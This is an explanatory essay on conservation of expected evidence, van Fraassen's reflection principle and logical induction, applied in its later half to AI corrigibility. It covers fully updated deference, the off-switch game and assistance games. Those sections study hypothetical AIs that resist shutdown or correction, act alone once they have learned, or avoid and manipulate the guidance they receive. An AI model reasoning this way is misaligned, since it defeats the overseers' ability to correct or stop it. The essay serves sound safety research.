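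The rule prevents an agent from counting every possible result in favour of the same conclusion. Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, complained in 1631 that courts treated an evil life as proof of witchcraft, but also a good life, because witches pretend to be virtuous. If both supported guilt, the judges should have been more confident of it before they asked how the accused had lived.

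### Selling low and buying high

An agent that breaks the rule can lose money in two trades. Suppose its credence in rain is 0.5, but it is certain that its credence tomorrow morning will be 0.8. Today it sells a bookmaker a 50-cent ticket that pays $1 if it rains. Tomorrow morning it buys the ticket back for 80 cents, so it loses 30 cents whether or not it rains. If it were certain that its credence would fall, the bookmaker would sell the ticket first and buy it back later.

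This simple trade works whenever the agent's present credence lies outside the range of credences it thinks it may hold later. If the credence lies inside that range but differs from the average, the bookmaker needs a more complicated set of bets, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave in 1984 to support a related principle.

### The reflection principle

Van Fraassen's reflection principle applies to an agent's opinion of its own future opinions:

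Cr(A | my credence in A at a later time will be *x*) = *x*

For example, supposing the agent will be 80% confident of rain tomorrow, it should be 80% confident now. If it satisfies the principle for every value of *x*, its present credence equals the average credence it expects to have later.

Unlike conservation of expected evidence, which is about what the barometer may show, reflection is about what the agent may come to believe. An agent can obey the laws of probability and still think that its future beliefs will be wrong. Briggs (2009) proves in *Distorted Reflection* that, given some idealizing assumptions, reflection follows if the agent is certain that it will conditionalize on true evidence.

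Reflection also requires more than a correct average. A pill could set a person's credence in rain to 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability. Someone with a credence of 0.5 who is about to take it expects no net change. But learning that the pill will produce 0.8 would give them no reason to raise their credence now, so they violate reflection.

The betting argument for reflection adapts Lewis's argument for conditionalization. In the earlier barometer example, the bookmaker sold three tickets whose payments depended partly on whether the barometer fell. Here the payments depend instead on whether the agent's credence in rain will be 0.6 tomorrow. If the agent's credence in rain today is 0.8 on the supposition that it will be 0.6 tomorrow, the same prices guarantee the agent the same loss of 10 cents.

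Van Fraassen later stopped relying on bets. His *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995) describes a forecaster who announces in the evening that the chance of rain is 50%, although the forecaster's own procedures guarantee a figure below 20% by morning. The evening forecast is defective even if nobody bets on it. But reflection provides no recipe for removing the incoherence, as *Bayesian Conditioning, the Reflection Principle, and Quantum Decoherence* (2011) points out. The forecaster could revise either the evening figure or the overnight procedure.

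### Changes that an agent should not adopt in advance

Like Lewis's argument, the derivation assumes that the agent has a complete list of the things it might learn, that no two of them overlap, and that whatever it learns is true. It also assumes that the agent knows what follows from its beliefs, updates by conditionalizing, and forgets nothing it already knows. If one of these assumptions fails, the agent may foresee a change in its beliefs and still be right not to make it now.

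In 1991, William Talbott used an example of forgetting to argue against reflection. Someone eating spaghetti tonight is sure of what is on the plate, but knows that in a year they will have forgotten this dinner and will remember only that they eat spaghetti one night in ten. Their credence that they ate it tonight will then be 0.1, yet it would be absurd to adopt that credence at the table. The diner will not have conditionalized, because nothing they expect to learn would justify 0.1 when added to what they know now. Van Fraassen replies to a similar example that people who forget should have no definite opinion about one particular day. But if the diner has to bet on that dinner a year later, one in ten is a sensible estimate.

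David Christensen imagined a drug that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. If the drug raises their confidence directly, they aren't conditionalizing on evidence. If it makes them hallucinate evidence, what they seem to learn is false. Either way, expecting to take the drug gives someone no reason to believe beforehand that they can fly.

A bookmaker can still profit by paying this person a cent for a ticket worth $1 if they can fly, then selling it back for 99 cents after the drug takes effect. Adopting a credence of 0.99 today would block that trade, but the person would then be willing to pay 99 cents today for a ticket that is almost certainly worthless. Leaving their wallet with a friend would be a better way to prevent the trade.

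Cases like these led Maher, in *Diachronic Rationality*, to reject the betting argument for reflection as fallacious. *Diachronic Dutch Books* asks whether Lewis's argument for conditionalization should then be rejected too. Briggs separates the two arguments by distinguishing incoherence from self-doubt. An agent that plans to violate conditionalization has faulty plans, while one that suspects it will be drugged may have good evidence about its future. Van Fraassen defends reflection without exceptions. He argues that people should commit to changing their minds only for good reasons, and that a state beyond their control doesn't count as an opinion. But a drugged person may still bet according to that state, which is what matters for predicting their behaviour.

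Future beliefs can be partly unreliable and still informative. Suppose a persuasive magician will tell someone how a fair coin landed, and they will be certain he is right. They are now 90% confident that he knows the result and will report it truthfully, and they think he will otherwise guess. Their present credence in heads, conditional on becoming certain of heads, should be 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.95. Briggs's general rule is to subtract from the future credence the amount by which one expects it to exceed what the evidence supports, which is 0.05 here.

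Briggs holds that reflection does apply when someone is sure that their future evidence will be genuine and that they will respond to it correctly. A scientist who meets these conditions may know that most discoveries like theirs are overturned within three months. The more likely they think it is that their own will be overturned, the less confident in it they should be now.

*Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* finds that a general form of reflection holds for agents that always know the time and never forget, but can fail for agents that lose track of time. In the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and Tuesday, and erase her memory of the first waking. Many philosophers think her credence in heads should be 1/2 on Sunday and 1/3 when she wakes, because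 two of the three possible wakings follow tails. If they are right, she can foresee the change but has no reason to make it on Sunday. The derivation assumes that the things she might learn are mutually exclusive, but after tails she wakes on both days.

Schwarz (2025) argues in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* that some foreseen changes in belief would still be mistakes when they happen. Suppose someone builds an exact duplicate of their own body and surroundings. On Monday they are confident that they once went to school. By Saturday the duplicate is awake and has the same apparent memories, so on a common view their evidence no longer shows which of the two they are. If they become undecided about whether they went to school, they will pay 90 cents on Monday for a ticket that pays $1 if they did, then sell it for 60 cents on Saturday.

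People who reasoned this way could also make themselves believe good news. Someone with a lump that might be cancer could arrange for 100 duplicates of themselves with harmless lumps, and then become confident that their own lump was harmless. Schwarz concludes that people should keep their earlier beliefs in such cases, even though their present evidence no longer supports those beliefs. The assumption of conditionalization fails here because the drop in confidence comes from losing information about which person they are.

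**New possibilities.** A doctor may divide all their credence between two diseases, then hear of a third that fits the symptoms better. The derivation adds up credences over a complete list of possibilities, but the doctor's list was incomplete. They had no earlier credence conditional on the third disease, so they can't conditionalize on it. Schwarz mentions new concepts as a possible exception to the rule that expected news should change nothing. The exception is limited because a doctor who knows that such surprises are common can reserve some credence for "something else", though they can't yet say how to divide it.

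### Conclusions that an agent has not yet computed

Few people take mind-altering drugs before a bet or build duplicates of themselves, but every real reasoner has conclusions it has not had time to reach. The laws of probability don't allow for this, because if A implies B, a coherent agent must be at least as confident of B as of A. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) apply this rule to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so a coherent agent must already be just as sure of it. If it is false, the agent must already give it a credence of 0. A coherent agent therefore never changes its mind by thinking, so the derivation doesn't apply to agents that change their minds this way.

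As with the unproved conjecture earlier, anyone who has done the calculation can make a sure profit from a reasoner that hasn't. Zollman and Dorst therefore argue in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book* (2024) that the bookmaker should have the same evidence and computational limits as the agent.

These limits don't justify every predictable change. Builders often forecast as if a project will go smoothly, although they would agree, if asked, that some setback is likely. A reader of the essay *Understanding Eliezer's “Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction”* gives this as an example of a forecast that almost any detail would lengthen. The essay argues that someone in that position should move their estimate now, unless the few remaining details would move it much further the other way. Builders can see that the forecast is too short without knowing which setback will occur.

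A limited reasoner therefore needs a standard that rules out only the errors it could find with little computation. Logical induction is an attempt to supply one. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them each day, while a slow program proves theorems one after another. Its probability for a statement is also the price at which it will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true.

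Garrabrant and colleagues require that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. A trader is efficient if the time needed to calculate its trades for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. This requirement is weaker than the ordinary Dutch book standard, which forbids every sure loss, because it permits limited losses and losses to traders that need too much computation.

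Their algorithm meets the standard by simulating its own opponents:

1. It goes through the possible efficient traders, adding more as time passes.
2. It gives each trader a budget, which limits what the trader can lose.
3. It combines them into one trading firm that would make unlimited profits if any of them could.
4. Each day it searches for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing, whichever statements turn out to be true. The limit is 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second, and half as much again each day after that.

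The firm can never gain more than $1 in total, so no efficient trader can make unlimited profits. Suitable prices always exist because the rules require trades to change smoothly with prices. The algorithm can raise the price of anything the firm wants to buy and lower the price of anything it wants to sell, until the firm stops trading or the price reaches $1 or $0, where the trade can't make money.

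A logical inductor can learn patterns long before it can prove them. If no efficient method can predict the later digits of pi, the inductor's probability that the *n*th digit is a 7 approaches 10% as *n* grows.

The inductor also satisfies a version of conservation, which Garrabrant and colleagues call "no expected net update". For any sequence of statements that a computer can list efficiently, the inductor's present probability for each statement gets arbitrarily close, as the sequence goes on, to its present estimate of the probability it will assign on a chosen later day.

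Two trades show why. Suppose a ticket on a statement costs 50 cents today, and a second ticket, which will pay whatever the first one costs next month, sells for 60 cents. A trader buys the first, sells the second and keeps 10 cents. Next month the trader sells the first ticket and uses the money to pay what is due on the second. If such gaps kept appearing, the trader could repeat this forever, which the standard forbids. But the standard allows a few gaps, so the inductor may still make some updates that an efficient trader could foresee.

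The inductor also satisfies a version of reflection. Roughly, if we condition on it later giving a statement a probability above 95%, its present probability for the statement is at least 95%. Paradoxical statements are an exception. Suppose a statement is true exactly when the inductor gives it a probability below 50% next month. The statement is false if the inductor gives it 50% or more, so the inductor's present probability for it, conditional on that happening, is correctly close to zero, although unrestricted reflection would require at least 50%.

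Garrabrant and colleagues consider the algorithm impractical because it uses computing power inefficiently and may take a very long time to approach good probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, add that its early beliefs can be almost anything. They also describe an unpublished modification by Sam Eisenstat, which imposes extra rules on statements too large for the inductor to have assigned probabilities to yet. These include statements that list all the probabilities it will assign later. Under these rules, we can treat each new set of probabilities as an observation and the inductor's update as conditionalization on it.

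*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) starts from the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. In its example, a program estimates the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 to 120. Before seeing any calculations, the program should guess 4.5 for each digit, or 90 in total. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 returns it to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate reaches the correct answer, 78. The program could not have predicted this fall of 12 at the start, although someone who had already done the calculations could have.

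One way to make the principle precise is to require that the program's estimate of its later estimate equal its present one. Before it reads the first proof, it should expect the revised total to be 90. But a program could pass this test by treating questions about its own estimates as a special case and repeating its current answer.

Christiano and colleagues therefore also consider a test based on an estimator's actual errors. The errors should average zero over a range of problems and be uncorrelated with certain simple clues. For one kind of problem, they prove that using a linear formula to calculate an estimate that passes is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows an efficient way to do such counting, but Christiano and colleagues find that approximate versions of the test are feasible under some assumptions.

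## The prediction that an advanced AI acts as if already updated

A good estimator can't predict its own errors, but someone else might be able to. Yudkowsky argues that people won't be able to predict an advanced AI's errors, so it will already act on conclusions they can foresee it reaching later. If he is right, a well-known plan for keeping AI under human control will fail. The plan is to make an AI unsure of its goal, so that it has a reason to accept correction from people who know more about that goal.

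### Errors that nobody can predict

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent epistemically efficient, relative to an observer and a subject, if the observer can't predict the direction of its errors on that subject. An efficient AI may be wrong about the number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but nobody should be able to say in advance that its estimate will be 10% too high, because the AI could use the same reasoning to correct the estimate.

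The article compares such an agent to the stock market. The share prices of large companies are often wrong and sometimes correct sharply. But someone who claims to have a reliable method for predicting 10% changes over the next month is almost certainly mistaken, because other traders would already have used it and moved the price. Companies themselves are not efficient in this way. A share price often jumps when a company dismisses a chief executive whom many investors had long considered a bad choice. The investors could see the error but couldn't profit from correcting it, so it lasted for years.

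In the article's comments, Paul Christiano objected that few arguments about superintelligence need an assumption as strong as efficiency in every subject, which roughly means being smarter than people in every way. He argued that the systems under discussion are usually smarter than people in only some ways, and that the safety problem doesn't change in kind when they overtake people in the last one. The reply was that efficiency is indeed often a stronger assumption than an argument needs, but that it is a very plausible result of enough cognitive power.

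Another reader tried to prove that a superintelligence must be efficient, arguing that it would correct any bias it knew about and would by definition be better than people at predicting its own remaining errors. The second premise assumes most of the conclusion. An AI could be dangerously capable and still have predictable biases in subjects where people can collect data more easily or learn from fewer examples, or where the AI has never checked its own record.

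### From foreseeable learning to present behaviour

Yudkowsky applies efficiency to the problem of making AI corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it or shut it down. An AI with a fixed goal has a reason to resist, because it can't pursue the goal once people have shut it down or given it a different one. An AI that is unsure of its goal, and believes people know more about it, seems to have a reason to cooperate. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that this reason will disappear in a sufficiently advanced AI:

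1. People can predict that the AI, after seeing all the evidence it can collect, will want to run things without human interference.
2. If the AI is efficient relative to people, it can predict this too.
3. A coherent agent can't foresee the direction in which its beliefs will move, so it must already have made any change it foresees. An advanced AI will at least appear coherent to people.
4. The AI will therefore act now as if it had already seen the evidence.

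Christiano's objection is weak here, because the AI needs to foresee only one thing about itself. Arbital notes that the reasoning of a very capable person, or perhaps less, would be enough for the second step. The third step is more doubtful, but an example will make it easier to test.

### Three possible goals

Suppose an AI believes that exactly one of three utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, is correct, and gives each a probability of 1/3. The goals conflict, so no outcome is nearly the best for all of them. For every outcome *o* that the AI could bring about, there is at least one goal *i* for which

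Uᵢ(o) ≪ max Uᵢ

Here max Uᵢ is the highest value of Uᵢ that the AI could achieve, and ≪ means "is much less than". The AI also believes that people's behaviour depends on which goal is correct. For example, if the correct goal is U₂, people will pursue their own values, V₂, and the results will be fairly good by the standard of U₂.

The AI begins to pursue U₁ and sees its programmers heading for the shutdown button. It concludes that U₁ is wrong, and now gives U₂ and U₃ a probability of one half each. It could continue with U₁, switch to U₂, switch to U₃, pursue the best compromise between U₂ and U₃, or let the programmers shut it down. Let *m* be the outcome of the compromise, and let v₂ and v₃ be what people would achieve by pursuing V₂ or V₃. The AI prefers shutdown to the compromise if

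0.5 × U₂(m) + 0.5 × U₃(m) < 0.5 × U₂(v₂) + 0.5 × U₃(v₃)

This can hold even if people are less capable than the AI and their values differ somewhat from its goals, because people can concentrate on one goal while the AI has to compromise. It fails if the compromise is good enough. For example, if the only possible goals are making paperclips and making staples, filling half the universe with each will probably score better than anything people would do.

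Arbital then adds a sixth option, in which the AI avoids shutdown, gathers all the evidence it can, and then pursues whatever goal the evidence supports. If ΔU is the AI's uncertain goal and E is the evidence, the AI would end up maximizing ΔU | E, its goal updated on that evidence. It would no longer need to compromise, so people would lose most of their advantage.

For example, suppose all three goals are still equally likely, and a score of 1 is the best the AI could do if it knew the correct goal. A compromise scores 0.4 whichever goal is correct, while informed people would score 0.8. Pursuing a single goal scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't, so a random guess has an expected score of 1/3. But if the AI can first study people and identify the correct goal 95% of the time, acting alone on what it learned has an expected score of (0.95 × 1) + (0.05 × 0) = 0.95.

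| Chance of identifying the correct goal | Compromise now | Let people take over | Learn, then act alone | AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.95 | Learn, then act alone |
| 85% | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.85 | Learn, then act alone |
| 80% | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Either of the last two |
| 60% | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Let people take over |
| 35% | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | Let people take over |

In the last row, the study is so unreliable that an AI acting alone would do better to ignore the result and compromise.

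Whether the AI defers also depends on its other estimates. If resisting shutdown had a 20% chance of ruining everything, the 95% case would have an expected score of only 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, and the AI would let people take over. It would also let them take over if it expected them to replace it with an improved AI that would score 0.97. As it becomes more capable, it will probably expect to learn more reliably and to resist with less risk.

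### When the list of goals is wrong

Arbital calls this the problem of fully updated deference. An AI that defers to people because it is uncertain loses that reason once it has learned all it can, and if it foresees this, it has a reason to resist shutdown now. Let T be the goal the AI would have after seeing all the evidence it could reasonably collect. If some uncertainty remains that no evidence can resolve, the AI would weight each possible goal Uᵢ by its probability P(i) and maximize the total, Σ P(i) × Uᵢ, so T is still a single utility function.

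If T matched what people really want, the AI's resistance would do little harm, because it would end up doing what they want anyway. People need to be able to shut it down in case T is wrong, but in that case the AI has much the same reason to resist as if its designers had given it T at the start. It also has a reason to stop people from changing its learning rule. The score of 0.95 is the AI's own estimate, which assumes that one of its three goals is correct. If people want something else entirely, the result could be worth nothing to them.

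The essay *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It doesn't know the colour, so it needs people until they tell it they like red. Then it kills them and makes red paperclips. The AI was uncertain and learned from people, but its uncertainty didn't extend to whether they wanted paperclips at all.

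*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a small programming error can have this effect. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which. There is a 10% chance that a sign error makes the robot value the bad result at 54 instead of −50. A robot with this error always takes the risky action, whatever the human orders, because it values both possible results above 1.

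The error therefore causes a loss of 50 in 5% of games, or 2.5 per game on average. No result is worth more than 2, so the human's expected value is negative. Letting the human order a shutdown before the damage doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores that order too. A switch that overrides the robot's decision raises the expected value to 0.9, but it fails if the robot finds a way to avoid it.

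One possible remedy is to make the AI believe that it can't learn its goal from observation. Arbital replies that the AI defers to people only if it thinks their behaviour depends on the correct goal, and in that case it can learn the goal by watching them. If people would do the same thing whatever the goal, with fairly good results for every goal, the AI could probably find something even better for every goal.

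The AI would need to believe that its conclusions will still be wrong after it has considered all the evidence, including the fact that people want to shut it down. Arbital compares this to a puzzle in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells someone that whichever of two cities they choose will be the wrong one. Some decision theories can represent that situation, but Arbital leaves open whether any of them can make an AI corrigible.

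### What the AI can foresee

Conservation of expected evidence rules out a shift in the AI's credences in a direction it can foresee, and the AI with three possible goals foresees no such shift. After studying people, it will have a credence of 0.95 in one goal and 0.025 in each of the others, but it doesn't know which goal will get the 0.95. Its expected later credence in U₁ is (1/3 × 0.95) + (2/3 × 0.025) = 1/3, the same as its present credence, so conservation doesn't require it to change its credences now.

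The AI does foresee that it will prefer acting alone to letting people take over, whichever goal the evidence supports. But it need not prefer acting alone yet, because "acting alone" stands for three different actions, one for each goal. Before the evidence arrives, each of these actions has an expected score of 1/3, while letting people take over scores 0.8. Similarly, a patient may know that a blood test will lead them to take one of three drugs, but they shouldn't take any of them before they get the result.

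However, the AI can compare plans. Studying people and then pursuing the goal that the evidence supports scores 0.95, so a coherent AI prefers this plan to letting people take over. It has a reason to keep the plan possible, just as the patient might cancel a holiday that would interfere with treatment. If shutdown would be permanent, the AI has a reason to avoid shutdown now. This follows from foresight and ordinary planning, without assuming that the AI has already updated.

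Much less follows about what the AI will do in the meantime. An AI that already knew its goal was U₂ could start pursuing it at once. The uncertain AI has to avoid steps that would be disastrous if U₁ or U₃ were correct, and it needs people to remain able to inform it. By its own estimate, it would also lose only 0.95 − 0.8 = 0.15 from being shut down, whereas an AI that knows its goal would lose 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If people only want to pause it and would let it continue its study later, the plan may give it no reason to resist.

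Arbital concludes that an uncertain AI will be as corrigible or incorrigible as one with T as its fixed goal. The example supports this for permanent shutdown, at least when learning is reliable, but not for most of the AI's other actions.

Conservation does apply to anything the AI can predict about the goal. In the paperclip story, every answer people might give leads to paperclips of some colour. The AI is therefore already certain that it wants paperclips, and it can begin collecting wire before it asks about the colour. More generally, if people and the AI can both foresee that its learning will lead to one goal, a coherent AI must already be confident of that goal. Its stated uncertainty would then give people little protection.

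### The value of free evidence

The advantage of learning first is an instance of a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. If an agent maximizes expected utility and conditionalizes on what it learns, then by its own estimate it never does worse by looking at free evidence before deciding. Ramsey had reached the result earlier in an unpublished note, and *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) finds another early version of the argument in a paper Hosiasson published in 1931.

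If the evidence has possible results *e* and the agent has possible actions *a*, the theorem is:

Σ Cr(e) × max EU(a | e) ≥ max EU(a)

The left side is the expected utility of choosing the best action after seeing the result, and the right side is that of choosing the best action now. The proof has three steps:

1. An action's present expected utility is the probability-weighted average of the expected utilities it will have after each possible result.
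2. An agent that decides now has to take the same action whatever the result would have been.
3. An agent that waits can take the best action for each result. This is at least as good in every case, so it is also at least as good on average.

Waiting is strictly better if the evidence might lead the agent to a better action than the one it would take now. In the example, the AI scores 0.4 if it has to act alone without learning. Studying people first never reduces its expected score below 0.4, however unreliable the study is.

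The theorem alone doesn't imply that the AI has a reason to resist shutdown. If people gave it enough time, an AI could study them and then let them take over. The conflict arises when shutdown would stop it from learning.

The theorem also requires that the agent give up nothing to get the evidence and that looking at it not affect the results of the agent's actions. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false". For example, an AI that studied people might alarm them into obstructing everything it did afterwards. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem doesn't extend to agents with imprecise beliefs or desires, given the plausible decision theories for such agents. An AI with gaps in its preferences might therefore lack the general reason to learn before acting.

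### The off-switch game

The same theorem can give an AI a reason to let people switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues treat a person's decision whether to use the switch as free evidence of what that person wants. A robot tries to maximize a human's utility but isn't sure what the human values. It has a plan worth U to the human. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or announce the plan and wait. If it waits, a rational human lets it continue when U is at least 0 and switches it off otherwise.

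Suppose the robot thinks the plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected utility of 2. Waiting has an expected utility of (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 0) = 6, because the human will stop the plan if it is bad. The robot therefore expects to gain 4 by leaving the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by waiting for a rational human, and that it expects a gain whenever it thinks the plan could be good or bad.

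If the human makes the wrong decision with probability *q*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*q*, so the robot waits only if *q* is below 0.4. If the robot is 90% sure that the plan is good, acting is worth 8 and waiting is worth 9 − 10*q*, so it waits only if *q* is below 0.1. A robot that is certain the plan is good will act at once if there is any chance that the human will wrongly stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it is sometimes better for a robot not to defer to a human. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

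They also derive a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Gain from waiting = σ² × R − |μ| × C

R is the average rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow the plan as its value increases, and C is the chance that the human overrules what the robot would otherwise do. If R is positive, greater uncertainty favours waiting. But designers can't just make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then know too little about people's preferences to choose useful plans.

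The game assumes that the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide. This is the sixth option in Arbital's example. The theorem is therefore compatible with Arbital's argument, which is about an AI that can also learn in other ways.

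Later research has found further exceptions. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the AI may each know things the other doesn't. An AI can always defer to a rational human who knows everything relevant, and never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant itself. When both have only part of the information, even an AI helping a perfectly rational human sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an AI might not value learning, or might not be certain of learning people's actual preferences.

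Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot supervised by an approximately rational person will remain under supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what that person wants. A single best estimate, such as the output of a standard neural network, isn't enough.

### Russell's defence of assistance games

Stuart Russell, who helped develop the off-switch game, has defended assistance games, the broader approach it belongs to. In an assistance game, a person and an AI try to maximize the same utility function, but only the person knows what it is. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* includes a short exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky about whether such an AI would accept shutdown.

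Russell argued that continuing to observe people is itself an action they might object to. While observing, the AI might be using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. If it isn't sure people would approve, it should tell them what it intends and let them switch it off. If the observation is guaranteed to be harmless, there is no need to worry about it.

Yudkowsky replied that the AI will stop learning when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, even if it is still uncertain. Because it can foresee this, it will protect itself now. Russell makes a good point about harm that the observation might do directly, but the main danger is what the AI will do once it has finished learning, when people may be unable to stop it.

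Russell also objected that the paperclip story depends on an unreasonable prior, which gives zero probability to every goal that doesn't involve paperclips. He argued that even if a prior ruled out people's true goal, the AI might settle on a goal that gave them 99.9% of the utility they could have had, which would probably be far better than they could achieve without help. Yudkowsky answered that every learning rule anyone knows how to state would lead the AI to a goal so far from human values that maximizing it would destroy everything people care about.

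The essay concludes that the disagreement is about whether an AI could end up with a model of human values that nobody can correct. Carey's robot example shows that this can happen even when the AI's prior over the human's preferences is correct, because the AI can still make errors when calculating value from those preferences. People want an off switch partly to protect themselves from such errors, so a guarantee that assumes the AI makes none is of limited use. Yudkowsky therefore has the stronger case about shutdown. Neither of them proves how much damage an error in the learning rule would do.

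One complaint is that learning human values only moves the problem to the choice of a learning rule. Russell replied that this is still real progress, just as writing a correct square root algorithm is real progress over trying to guess the square root of a number with a trillion digits. Yudkowsky agreed that a correct learning rule is almost certainly much simpler than a full description of human values, but said that this doesn't make an AI with the wrong rule any easier to shut down.

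The essay also presents the practical objection that nobody knows how to build assistance games into systems trained by modern methods. Russell thought this was true only of AI based on deep learning. There has since been some progress. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero, the first scalable method for solving assistance games, which helps effectively in Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

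### Evidence that only people can supply

Arbital's sixth option is attractive only if the AI can learn well without submitting to people. In the example with three goals, an AI that could identify the correct goal only 60% of the time without people's cooperation would let them take over.

But an AI may need people's knowledge without needing their supervision. It could keep asking them questions and still refuse to let them switch it off. It would have a reason to defer only if the information came from people being in control. This could happen if people often discover what they want only by seeing a plan under way and stopping it. Even then, the AI would have less reason to defer as it became better at predicting when they would stop it.

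Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, points out that oversight can correct an AI's mistakes in carrying out a goal, as well as mistakes about the goal. An AI that knows exactly what people want may still benefit if they notice that its bridge design is unsafe. This reason to accept oversight can remain after the AI has learned its goal, but only while people can catch errors that the AI can't. If the AI is efficient relative to people in every subject, people can't systematically catch such errors.

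How an AI interprets people's behaviour matters too. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), Lazarski and Fisac study a robot that helps a person build one of two shapes from blocks. The person wants the first shape, which needs the next block beside the stack. The second shape needs one block beside the stack and one on top, in either order.

If the robot assumes that the person acts as if building alone, placing a block beside the stack is only weak evidence for the first shape, because someone who wanted the second shape would place it there half the time. The robot's credence in the first shape rises from *b* to at most 2*b*/(1 + *b*). If *b* is 0.3, it rises to at most about 0.46, so the second shape is still more likely by the robot's estimate, and the robot completes it. The robot also completes the second shape if the person puts the block on top. A robot that starts with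 a credence above 2/3 in the second shape will therefore build it whatever the person does, even if the person wants the first.

Lazarski and Fisac's solution is a robot that treats the person's moves as deliberate signals. Someone who wanted the second shape would have put the block on top, because only that shape allows it. If the person puts the block beside the stack instead, they must want the first shape. For problems of this type, the person can correct the robot whatever its initial credences, as long as the right shape is on its list of possible goals.

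### Learning goals without Bayesian updating

The argument about fully updated deference assumes that the AI treats the correct goal as an unknown fact and judges its future actions by what it will then know. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) examines agents that learn their values in other ways. Its example is an agent evenly divided over whether it should bake cakes or kill people. The agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask for guidance first.

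A Bayesian agent would ask whether cake or death is right. Half the time it would learn that cake is right and score 1, and half the time it would learn that death is right and score 3, for an expected score of 2. If it didn't ask, it would cause three deaths and have an expected score of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

An agent with what Armstrong calls the naive problem judges its future actions by its present values, under which one cake is worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to make the cake or cause the deaths, so it expects a score of 1. It therefore avoids asking and causes the three deaths, for an expected score of 1.5.

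The sophisticated problem affects an agent that judges its actions by its future values, but changes those values only when someone tells it to. Suppose it knows that the answer will be "cake". If it asks, it will value only cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it will remain evenly divided between valuing cake and valuing death, and score 1.5 by causing three deaths, so it again avoids asking. If baking cakes were easier than causing deaths, it would instead try to make someone tell it that cake is right. The agent tries to manipulate what it learns because it doesn't act as if it had already updated.

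Armstrong's first remedy is a rule he calls "conservation of expected ethics", under which no action may change the expected probability that a given utility function is correct. This rule isn't enough. Suppose the agent thinks two things are equally likely to be the right one to make. It can make three of one or one of the other, and will learn which is easier before it chooses. It expects to score 1.5 by making three of the easier one. If a reliable source would tell it that the harder one is right, it would expect to score only 1, so it avoids hearing this. Avoiding the source doesn't break the rule, because the probability that each option is right is one half either way.

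Armstrong therefore strengthens the rule to cover probabilities conditional on any fact *h*. If C(u) means that utility function *u* is correct, then for every action *a*:

E[P(C(u) | h, a)] = P(C(u) | h)

An agent that follows this rule and judges its future actions by its future values can't gain by manipulating what it learns. Armstrong doesn't know how to design one and suspects the rule may be too strict to be useful. Such an agent could still prefer to avoid shutdown until it had learned its values, so the problem of fully updated deference would remain.

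His other solution is to make the agent indifferent to changes in its values. When it receives an authorized instruction to replace utility function *u* with *v*, its new utility function becomes:

v − E(v | the change happens) + E(u | the change is blocked) + a constant

The two expectations cancel any gain or loss the agent would expect from the change, so it has no reason to cause or prevent it. The agent pursues *u* as if nothing were going to change, then pursues *v* after the change. Even if it foresees the change, it doesn't act on *v* in advance.

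One drawback is that the agent would sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain in what it values now. Another is that it has no reason to protect the mechanism that changes its values, or to include it in other agents it builds. Carey tests a simple version in which a robot expects the same reward whether or not people shut it down. The robot lets them use the off switch if avoiding it has even a slight downside, but avoids it if doing so has a slight benefit.

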